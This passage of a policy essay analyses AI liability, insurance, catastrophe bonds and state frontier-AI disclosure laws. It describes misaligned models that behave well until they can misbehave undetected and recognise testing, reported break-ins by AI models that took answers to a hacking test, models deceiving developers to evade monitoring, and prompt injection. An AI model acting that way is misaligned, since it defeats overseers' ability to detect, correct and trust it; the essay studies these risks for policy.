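Without the patch, the scheme works as Weil intends and the developer buys the real fix. The patch saves the developer $430 million and leaves the catastrophe as likely as before, unless the jury notices that near misses have become rarer and raises the award to match. Even a higher award works only if the developer can pay it. If the developer can pay only $4 billion, its expected cost with the patch is $220 million, and it still prefers the patch to the real fix.

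Weil writes that a developer saves nothing in punitive damages by reducing only compensable harm, unless it can eliminate that harm entirely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he worries that companies might "iron out" the compensable cases without solving the catastrophic risk. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because billion-dollar awards would add to the existing pressure to keep whichever training methods produce the fewest visible problems.

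Developers could also suppress the warning by settling in secret. Weil has suggested diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would avoid paying $20 million to someone who suffered $100,000 of harm. But suppose half of a $1 billion award went to the fund. Any settlement between $500 million and $1 billion would then be better for both the plaintiffs and the developer than a plaintiffs' win in court. They could settle for $700 million and agree to keep it secret, and the fund would get nothing. A legislature that wanted such a fund would need to give it a share of settlements too.

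### How common near misses have to be

A developer can pay only a limited amount for each near miss, even if it is honest and has no patch available. In the Noema essay, Weil explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, he doubts that punitive damages would give developers enough reason to prevent the most extreme risks.

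He gave a more exact version in July 2025, in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. His example is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, where the largest insurable loss is $1 trillion. Near misses must then be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe, so the developer must expect at least a 1% chance of one. The $1 trillion limit is generous, since Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion. At that limit, near misses would have to be 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe.

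Extinction stretches the arithmetic further. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would come to $80,000 trillion, ignoring future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of that is worth $80 billion. If a developer could pay $1 trillion, an 8% chance of a near miss would be enough. If it could pay only $10 billion, it would have to expect eight near misses from a single system. (Existing American law might put the damages for a painless extinction at zero, because in almost every state, wrongful death suits compensate survivors and not the dead. Weil would change this by statute, though he doubts that any court would follow the logic that far.)

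The scheme can still be useful if it collects less than the full amount. If the real fix in the table cost $50 million instead of $200 million, the developer would buy it even if it expected to pay only a little over a fifth of the proper punitive damages. Weil makes this point himself, and it holds as long as cheap safety measures remain unused.

### What American courts would allow

A court can add punitive damages only if the plaintiff has a valid claim. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. To win punitive damages, they must usually also prove malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that they could rarely do so against an AI developer.

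The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages will satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. In the worked example, a nine-to-one limit would cap punitive damages at $90 million, so the developer would expect to pay $45 million for a $500 million risk.

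An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), is more favorable to Weil. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of harm, a ratio of 526 to 1. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, a law firm's account, quotes an illustration from the case, of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and, by sheer chance, only breaks a $10 pair of glasses, which is a near miss in exactly Weil's sense. Four justices also rejected TXO's complaint that it had no notice that a jury might rely on potential harm.

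But TXO had run a fraudulent scheme and the gunman was reckless, while a developer might have tested its model thoroughly. The *State Farm* opinion also refers to potential harm "to the plaintiff", and a participant in Weil's clinical trial would bear only one eight-billionth of the loss from a world-ending catastrophe. Oregon's highest court once held that a jury could punish a tobacco company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that judgment in 2007 in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*. Some lower courts have still used potential harm to justify large awards, and *State Farm at Three*, a law journal article, criticises them for relying on "dubious notions" of it.

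Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to adopt his proposal on their own, since they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called "much more prestigious people than I am". He has more hope for legislation, which could drop the malice requirement and warn developers in advance that they would pay for uninsurable risks. A statute would address the objection about notice, but it is much less clear that it would let one plaintiff collect damages for a danger to the whole world.

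The proposal also faces political obstacles. Weil acknowledges that legislatures that change tort law almost always make it harder to sue, though he thinks an alarmed legislature might see his proposal as mild compared with a ban on training large models. Even the ARCH Act leaves out near misses.

### Asking a jury for the odds of catastrophe

Even without the legal obstacles, a jury would have to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. The sum of the expected harms is a lower bound, since nobody can list every possibility. The evaluators must also judge the risk as it looked when the developer trained or deployed the model. They can use the near miss to decide where to look, but they may not raise their estimates just because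 it happened.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked what the clinical trial was a near miss for. Weil answered that it depends on what the system could have done. Perhaps the risk was small if the system had basic agency but could not have built a bioweapon. But if it could have seized power and only lacked goals beyond the six-month study, the developer had been lucky and should pay accordingly.

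The break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026 show how hard this would be. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, uses them to argue for strict liability rather than Weil's kind of damages, but they look like the near misses Weil has in mind. Porcaro counts at least four breaches, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models reportedly took answers to a test of hacking skill, which is fairly harmless. OpenAI's expert might tell a jury that the model broke in only to pass its test, and put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in a hundred million. The plaintiff's expert might say one in ten thousand. N is $10,000 on the first estimate and $100 million on the second, and the facts of the breach would not show which is closer to the truth.

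Weil replies that juries' estimates can be noisy as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect. He offers no evidence that juries would be unbiased about risks this small. Even if they were, noise would make the developer pay too little on average whenever some awards were more than it could afford. In the worked example, suppose that half of juries would award $200 million and the other half $1.8 billion, so that the average is the correct $1 billion. If the company goes bankrupt paying anything above $1 billion, it pays an average of only $600 million.

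Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to vary widely and to leave out much of the available information. Developers might then see spending on good lawyers as less risky than spending on safety. He proposes that the government charge developers a fee in advance, based on surveys of experts.

Weil's best answer is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury has at least seen a particular system fail, while a regulator must make its estimate earlier and with less information. This is true, but a jury has to name a specific figure, and a regulator can often work with a much rougher estimate. To require a $20 million safeguard, for example, a regulator only has to believe that the safeguard prevents more than $20 million of expected harm.

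A legislature could narrow the jury's task by setting a fixed formula for punitive damages. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that raises damages for each item an incident meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the weights arbitrary and doubts that items such as self-improvement have yes-or-no answers. He would welcome a better formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate, but he doesn't think anyone yet has the technical knowledge to write one.

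### Models that bide their time

The scheme works least well for a model that behaves well until it could misbehave successfully, as in Lurkville. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that very capable systems might either cause no trouble or do something terrible and get away with it.

Weil thinks there would often be near misses. A model might attempt a takeover and fail, or have goals so short-term that it doesn't mind getting caught. He adds that even if one model would produce no near misses, a very similar one might, and a developer choosing a training method doesn't know which it will get. If nine in ten of the misaligned models that a method produces are impatient enough to cause near misses, the developer has good reason to fear lawsuits, and the steps it takes to avoid them may also prevent the patient one.

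The argument depends on that proportion, which could easily fall as models improve. A more capable model is better able to recognize that it would benefit from waiting, and current models can often tell when someone is testing them. Developers also withdraw or retrain the models they catch, which leaves the undetected ones on the market. The threat of punitive damages could therefore weaken just as the risk of catastrophe grows.

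Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly where near misses are rare. In 2024 he wrote that developers and insurers who felt sure of avoiding near misses might rationally take too much risk, though he saw no strong reason to expect this. By July 2025 he wanted a regulator as a backstop, mainly to decide how much insurance each developer must carry. The regulator could also ask a court to stop a company from training or deploying a model when liability and insurance were not enough, for instance because the model carried a 5% chance of human extinction or because near misses were too unlikely. He expected such a regulator to be politically very difficult to create, and he was not optimistic about controlling the risk at all if near misses turn out to be that rare.

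## Insurance requirements and who would cover the largest losses

Liability cannot fully deter a company that could never pay the damages, so the usual remedy is to require insurance. Before training or releasing a frontier model, the developer would have to hold a policy that pays people the model harms, up to a set amount. Nearly every US state has a similar rule for car owners. An AI insurance requirement would ensure that some money is available after an accident. It would also make the developer pay a premium while the managers who chose the safeguards are still in their jobs.

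### Why let an insurer set the price

A jury or a regulator loses no money by misjudging a risk, but an insurer does. If it charges too little, it pays the difference, and if it charges too much, a rival takes the customer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in an online magazine on AI policy, gives the example of American car insurers. Because they pay the claims, they fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, and they have no use for a flattering rating. (An auditor that a developer hires to certify its models has no such stake.)

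Nuclear power offers evidence that insurers can estimate the risk of rare accidents with very little data. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that they had the right order of magnitude. A government report of the period estimated one in every 20,000 years. This is only one success, though, and it involved machines that changed slowly and that inspectors could examine in person, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete before its policy is due for renewal.

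Insurers can also be more flexible than regulators. A safety rule usually requires every company to adopt the same safeguard, while an insurer can offer discounts for many safeguards and let each developer choose the ones that cost less than they save in premiums.

Underwriters assess a risk for an insurer, decide whether to cover it, and set the price and conditions. Trout and his co-authors concede that underwriters lose the leverage to insist on good practice when insurers are competing hard for customers. They want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to demand minimum standards.

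Governments can also have insurers estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. Each year a US federal office asks companies that sell terrorism cover to model their losses from a hypothetical attack. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would be cheap and would give officials some loss estimates before there are any claims. But insurers have much less reason to price a risk accurately when they aren't selling cover at that price.

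### How an insurer changes a firm's conduct

Insurance on its own tends to make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers pay for the resulting losses, so they have developed measures to limit it, and a developer that needed cover would face them at every stage of the policy.

Trout and colleagues want underwriters to assess an AI agent before agreeing to insure it. Underwriters would ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight there is, and what powers the person in charge of AI risk has. Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so testers would also run the system on the kind of work it will do, to see how often it fails, and then attack it, to see how badly it can fail. If the law requires insurance, insurers can keep a product off the market by refusing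 to cover it.

In the formula that Trout's group sketches, the insurer bases the premium on the expected loss, which is the cost of a failure times its probability times how much the customer uses the system. The insurer then adjusts this for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers will claim at once, and adds a profit margin. A better design therefore earns a discount. For example, some defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email hijack an agent, keep the agent's commands strictly apart from the data it reads. Others only look for suspicious text, which a clever attacker can disguise, so an insurer should charge more for a system that relies on them. For comparison, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers take off as much as 25% for excellent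 security.

The policy's terms also affect who bears a loss. A deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the policyholder. A condition may let the insurer refuse a claim if the developer has stopped running the tests it promised to run. A compulsory scheme would have to stop insurers from using such a condition against victims, who broke no promise. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy, leaving someone else to bear it. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are pulling back from AI.

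Trout and his co-authors suggest that inspections continue while the policy runs, with a test of the system every quarter and an audit of the whole company every year. The insured company would have time to fix what the auditors find before they return. If it fixed nothing, it would pay higher premiums or lose its cover. Trout and his co-authors would eventually like AI companies to send insurers data on how customers use their models, such as how often an agent moves money or a safety filter blocks a request.

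Finally, insurers learn from claims. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to find out what was harming patients. Adopting the resulting practices cut premiums by 15–25%, and anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the insurers' work doesn't explain the whole decline. AI changes faster than medicine, and a developer may have replaced a model before anyone learns from a claim involving it.

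An insurer can also respond to a near miss, even though a court may have no harm to compensate. If a model breaks out of a test environment but does no damage, the insurer can still raise the premium or demand changes before renewal. But the insurer has to learn of the incident first, and Trout's group doubts that developers will voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations.

### What the premium does in the worked example

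In the earlier example, a fault has a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of harm to outsiders, and a $40 million fix cuts that chance to 0.2%. Suppose strict liability applies and the developer has almost no assets, so any money the victims get comes from its insurer. A fair premium equals the insurer's expected payout. With $1 billion of compulsory cover, that is $10 million without the fix (1% of $1 billion) and $2 million with it. The last column of the table adds the $4 million in lost sales that the fix also prevents.

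| Compulsory cover | Fair premium without the fix | Fair premium with the fix | Developer's total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| $4.5 billion | $45 million | $9 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $84 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $40 million | $164 million |

If the developer must carry $1 billion of cover, fixing the fault costs more than three times what it saves, so the developer pays the $10 million premium and leaves the fault alone. With $10 billion of cover, the fix saves twice what it costs. The developer breaks even at $4.5 billion of cover. A small requirement can therefore appear to regulate the developer while only adding to its overheads.

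The premium also depends on the liability rule, since an insurer pays only what its customer owes, so an insurance requirement adds little to a weak rule. If victims had to prove negligence and had a 10% chance of succeeding, the fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be only $10 million. The fix would reduce that premium to zero, because a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, but the total saving of $14 million would still be far less than $40 million.

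An insurance requirement also adds less when the developer is rich. A company that could pay $20 billion itself would already have good reason to buy the fix under strict liability, so the requirement would help mainly by having an outsider inspect the company's work. The calculation also assumes that the insurer can tell a repaired model from an unrepaired one, which is doubtful when the fault is hidden.

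### Cover that grows with a model's capabilities

A flat insurance requirement would suit hardly anyone, because ten billion dollars of cover may be sensible for a model that could shut down a power grid but excessive for one that can only summarise documents. Weil wants the required amount to rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk he gave at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists this as part of his framework, along with strict liability and punitive damages.

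In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect the necessary amount of insurance to grow. As models improve, they should fail less often through incompetence, but harm from misalignment may increase, because a more capable model can do more damage when it pursues the wrong goal and capabilities have historically advanced faster than alignment. Three co-authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research laboratory, so they have a commercial interest in the growing market they describe.

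The amount of cover should reflect the worst that a model could plausibly do, and the price per dollar of cover should reflect how likely that is. A very capable model that an insurer believed to be well aligned would need a large policy, but at a low rate. If every developer had to carry just $1 billion, an insurer would not care whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $20 billion, because it would lose $1 billion either way. A requirement that rose with the harm a model could do would also make the developer pay for a dangerous ability as soon as the model had it, giving the developer a reason to leave it out. A company might decide, for example, that detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more infectious isn't worth another $5 billion of cover.

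A regulator would probably have to measure these capabilities, because developers would save money by testing half-heartedly for dangerous ones, so insurers would not replace government judgement entirely. A more immediate problem is that requiring more cover than insurers will sell amounts to a ban. Policies designed specifically for AI pay out at most about $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, which is 0.5% of the cover that made the fix clearly worthwhile. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 therefore arrange different sources of money in layers, with each paying only for losses too large for the one below.

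### Policies for businesses that use AI agents

The bottom layer would cover everyday failures, such as an agent that leaks customer data, deletes a company's code or gives unreasonable financial advice. Trout and colleagues write mostly about the businesses that build or use such agents. They think large firms could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers pooled incident data, agreed on policy wording and judged customers by common technical standards.

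Their model for the standards is Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. It tested products, insurers came to look for its mark, and building codes later required certification of this kind. Of the four AI standards that Trout's group compares, only AIUC-1 requires set scores on quarterly tests for certification. The other three require or recommend testing without setting a pass mark.

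This layer leaves much of the cost of hidden failures in frontier models uncovered. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. The paper therefore recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. This is a sensible way to keep an insurer solvent, but a business whose agent failed because of a model fault would have to bear the loss or sue the developer. Insurers would also struggle to apply the exclusion, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own setup caused the failure.

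The lead author and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops AIUC-1, and others work for insurers and brokers. They disclose AIUC's conflict of interest where they compare the standards, and they acknowledge that private companies could insure almost no losses above about $50 billion. Still, their forecast of cover in the billions by 2030 comes partly from people who hope to sell it.

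### A mutual owned by the developers

Ordinary insurance works by collecting premiums from many customers, few of whom claim in any year. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and one claim could exceed everything they had ever paid in. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. All three authors work for AIUC, so they have an interest here too. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, also by the three, traces the idea to a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

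A mutual would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. Suppose five equal members share all claims, each has $10 billion of cover, and one has the fault from the worked example. Fixing it would cost that member $40 million and cut the mutual's expected claims by $80 million. The member would save $16 million as its share of the claims and $4 million in avoided lost sales, or $20 million in total, so it would not pay for the fix voluntarily. The other four would save $64 million between them, so they would have good reason to insist on the fix, by raising that member's premium or threatening to expel it. They also employ people who understand frontier models, which most insurers do not.

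This works only if the other members find out. Developers guard their training methods closely and may not want rivals' engineers to read their incident reports. If all five skip the same expensive precaution, none of them has a reason to complain. They may also use similar methods and so suffer similar failures at the same time, leaving none of them able to pay for the others' losses.

Nuclear power provides the main precedent. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then declined sharply. But the mutual sells property insurance, whereas AI needs cover for harm to the public, which a separate group of insurers provides for nuclear plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder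 on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to make the reactor safe and clean up after an accident, and only this mutual sells it.

The nuclear operators were protecting themselves as well as their neighbours, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions. An AI model that wrecks outsiders' computers leaves its developer's data centres intact, so members of an AI mutual would worry as much about one another's accidents only if the law made them pay for harm to outsiders. Even then, the mutual could pay no more than its members and reinsurers could provide, so a loss that bankrupted several of them would go largely uncovered.

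### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers do, and they already use some of it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose the same for AI. The bond would work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets.
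2. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which does the job of an insurance premium.
3. If a catastrophe meets the conditions written into the bond, known as the trigger, some or all of the money goes towards paying for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If nothing happens before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

The trigger is difficult to define. It could be a court award of damages, which would be accurate, but victims might wait years for it. It could be a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own, which would be fast but would require somebody to decide in advance which measurements count as a catastrophe. Or it could be total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments over which company was responsible but makes careful developers help pay for losses that careless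 ones cause. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event would freeze the money but nobody would receive it until a court confirmed liability.

They expect cover to be expensive. Investors who expect to lose 2% a year would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much for taking on a risk they understand poorly, so the coupon would be 10–14% of the sum covered. To reward safety, part of the coupon would rise and fall with an independent index of each developer's safety practices. They imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 2.5% of the $20 billion disaster in the worked example. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even that would leave at least three quarters of the loss uncovered.

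One advantage of the high price is that it strengthens the incentive to make the fix. At five to seven times the expected loss, $1 billion of cover in the worked example would cost $50–70 million without the fix and $10–14 million with it. The saving of at least $40 million would pay for the fix, whereas the saving on a fair premium for the same cover would not. This assumes that investors would cut their price in proportion to the risk. But much of what they charge is for uncertainty about the odds, which a fix they cannot check would not reduce.

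Investors also have reason to hesitate over AI catastrophe bonds because a catastrophe would probably push down technology shares, so they would lose money on both at once. Reti and Weil think investors could hedge by holding the bonds while betting against technology stocks. They add that if nobody will buy a bond at a plausible price, it would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume. A lack of buyers might mean that, but investors also avoid things they don't understand. Trout and colleagues put catastrophe bonds at only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, and argue that AI bonds would still need the same costly inspections as insurance.

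### A state backstop on the nuclear model

Above the private layers, most of these plans turn to the government, and the usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it because electric utilities and reactor suppliers would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for a single accident:

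| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the policies in the first layer, and the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. Reactor owners pay into the industry layer only after an accident happens somewhere, and then at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. In return for the limit, they accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, which gives victims a much easier case than they would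 have under negligence.

No accident has yet reached the industry layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation in 2011, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion. Reactor owners are protected above that limit, so victims would depend on Congress for the rest. The act does not specify where that money would come from.

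Critics call the limit a subsidy, and it can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm. In the worked example, if the law capped the developer's liability at $10 billion, the fix would still save it $84 million. But if the only available fix cost $100 million, the developer would not buy it, even though it would prevent $160 million of expected harm. The government could correct this by charging for the layer it covers, as Trout proposed in 2024 with his fee based on surveys of experts. Trout and colleagues add that a government that promises help in advance can demand security measures or disclosure in return, while a bailout after the disaster comes too late to secure them.

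An AI version of the nuclear pool would also have far fewer companies to share the cost. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) adapts the nuclear structure, with compulsory private insurance at the bottom, then an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme losses. Its pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, whereas the nuclear pool covers accidents too large for a single policy. A few companies could more easily afford to cover these smaller losses, but careful developers would help pay for a careless one's losses unless contributions varied with each company's record.

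Some losses would fall outside every layer of coverage. Premiums don't reflect diffuse harms with no obvious plaintiff, because nobody has a claim for an insurer to pay. Trout's group accepts that no institution can insure against human extinction either, but hopes that covering lesser disasters with the same causes would also reduce that risk. Weil hopes for much the same from damages for near misses.

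## Incident reporting and transparency laws

An insurer cannot charge extra for a fault it does not know about. In the worked example, only the developer knows that its model has a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage. Customers pay the usual price, the insurer charges the usual premium, and investors value the company as if the fault did not exist. After a disaster, the victims might never learn that the developer had turned down a $40 million fix, so a negligence claim could fail.

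Supporters of mandatory disclosure want it to come first because a legislature can order companies to report what they know without deciding which safeguards they should use. This helps when the right safeguards may change within months. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for much the same reason.

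Disclosure could also make negligence law more demanding. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case in which an American court found it negligent to run a tugboat without a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. Courts can reason this way about AI only if they know which precautions exist and roughly what they cost. Once one developer has published a useful test, rivals will find it harder to defend not using it. Careful developers may also benefit. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that a good safety record reduces a nuclear operator's liability and makes insurance easier to get.

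### When companies disclose voluntarily

Economists have good reason to ask whether such laws are needed. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that sellers who can prove their quality should reveal it voluntarily, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet.

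Suppose each developer knows how its model scored on a safety test, scores range evenly from 0 to 90, and buyers pay more for a higher score. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but can't fake it. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that every model scored 45, the average, so every developer above 45 publishes. Buyers then assume that the remaining models scored 22.5, the average of the scores below 45, so the developers between 22.5 and 45 publish too. This continues until every developer that scored above 0 has published. Sellers in Akerlof's used-car market can't do the same because they have no way to prove that a car is good.

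Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument fails when a seller may not know about the fault. Suppose a quarter of the developers never ran the test, and buyers can't tell which ones. Buyers will now assume that a silent developer's model would score 30, which is right on average because half of the silent models are untested and average 45, while the other half did badly and average 15. Every developer that scored below 30 will therefore keep quiet, and buyers won't be able to tell even the worst of them from a developer that never ran the test.

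Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that a seller can prove its claim. Although a test can show that a model lied, no test can yet show that it never will. A careful developer and a careless one can both truthfully report that they found no deception, and the careless one will find this easier because it searched less thoroughly.

Finally, a seller loses money by staying silent only if buyers care about what it might be hiding, and they have little reason to care about harm to strangers. If buyers don't pay less for a silent developer's product, the argument fails at its first step.

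A law can require companies to report faults even when buyers are indifferent, and it can reduce ignorance by requiring assessments, but companies still cannot report a fault that no test reveals.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried liability before it settled on disclosure. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models above a training threshold of $100 million of computing power, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

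If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages. Like the ARCH Act, the bill would have voided contracts that shifted this liability to someone else.

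This was a negligence rule that only the state could enforce, which made it much milder than the strict liability Weil wants. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. California then convened a group of experts and in 2025 enacted SB 53, which follows their recommendations. Another California State Assembly analysis, written before SB 53 became law, called it narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". SB 53 creates no new right to damages, though it leaves existing law in place.

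### What the three states require

*California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. The developer also sends the state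 a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

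- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to escape its controls.

The deception clause comes closest of any provision in these laws to covering latent misalignment, because it is the only one of the four clauses that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

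Each of these conditions excludes many cases. A model that lies to customers about its work doesn't count, because it hasn't deceived its developer. A model that deceives testers who set out to provoke deception doesn't count either, although such tests are one of the most likely ways to discover the problem. That exclusion is sensible because researchers routinely provoke bad behaviour and shouldn't have to file a report whenever they succeed. The developer must also make the difficult judgement of whether its own product has increased catastrophic risk. The clause is probably the only one that could have applied to the break-ins of July 2026.

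New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's thresholds and four categories almost word for word. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The biggest addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

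| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours |
| Deadline in an emergency | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
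| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the deadlines and recipients come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The firm thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. A draft bill in Congress copies much of their approach (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

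### Who gets to see the reports

The public can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, although developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. But California and New York exempt incident reports and the summaries about internal use from public-records requests. Officials can share incident reports with other parts of government, and each state will publish an anonymized summary of them once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

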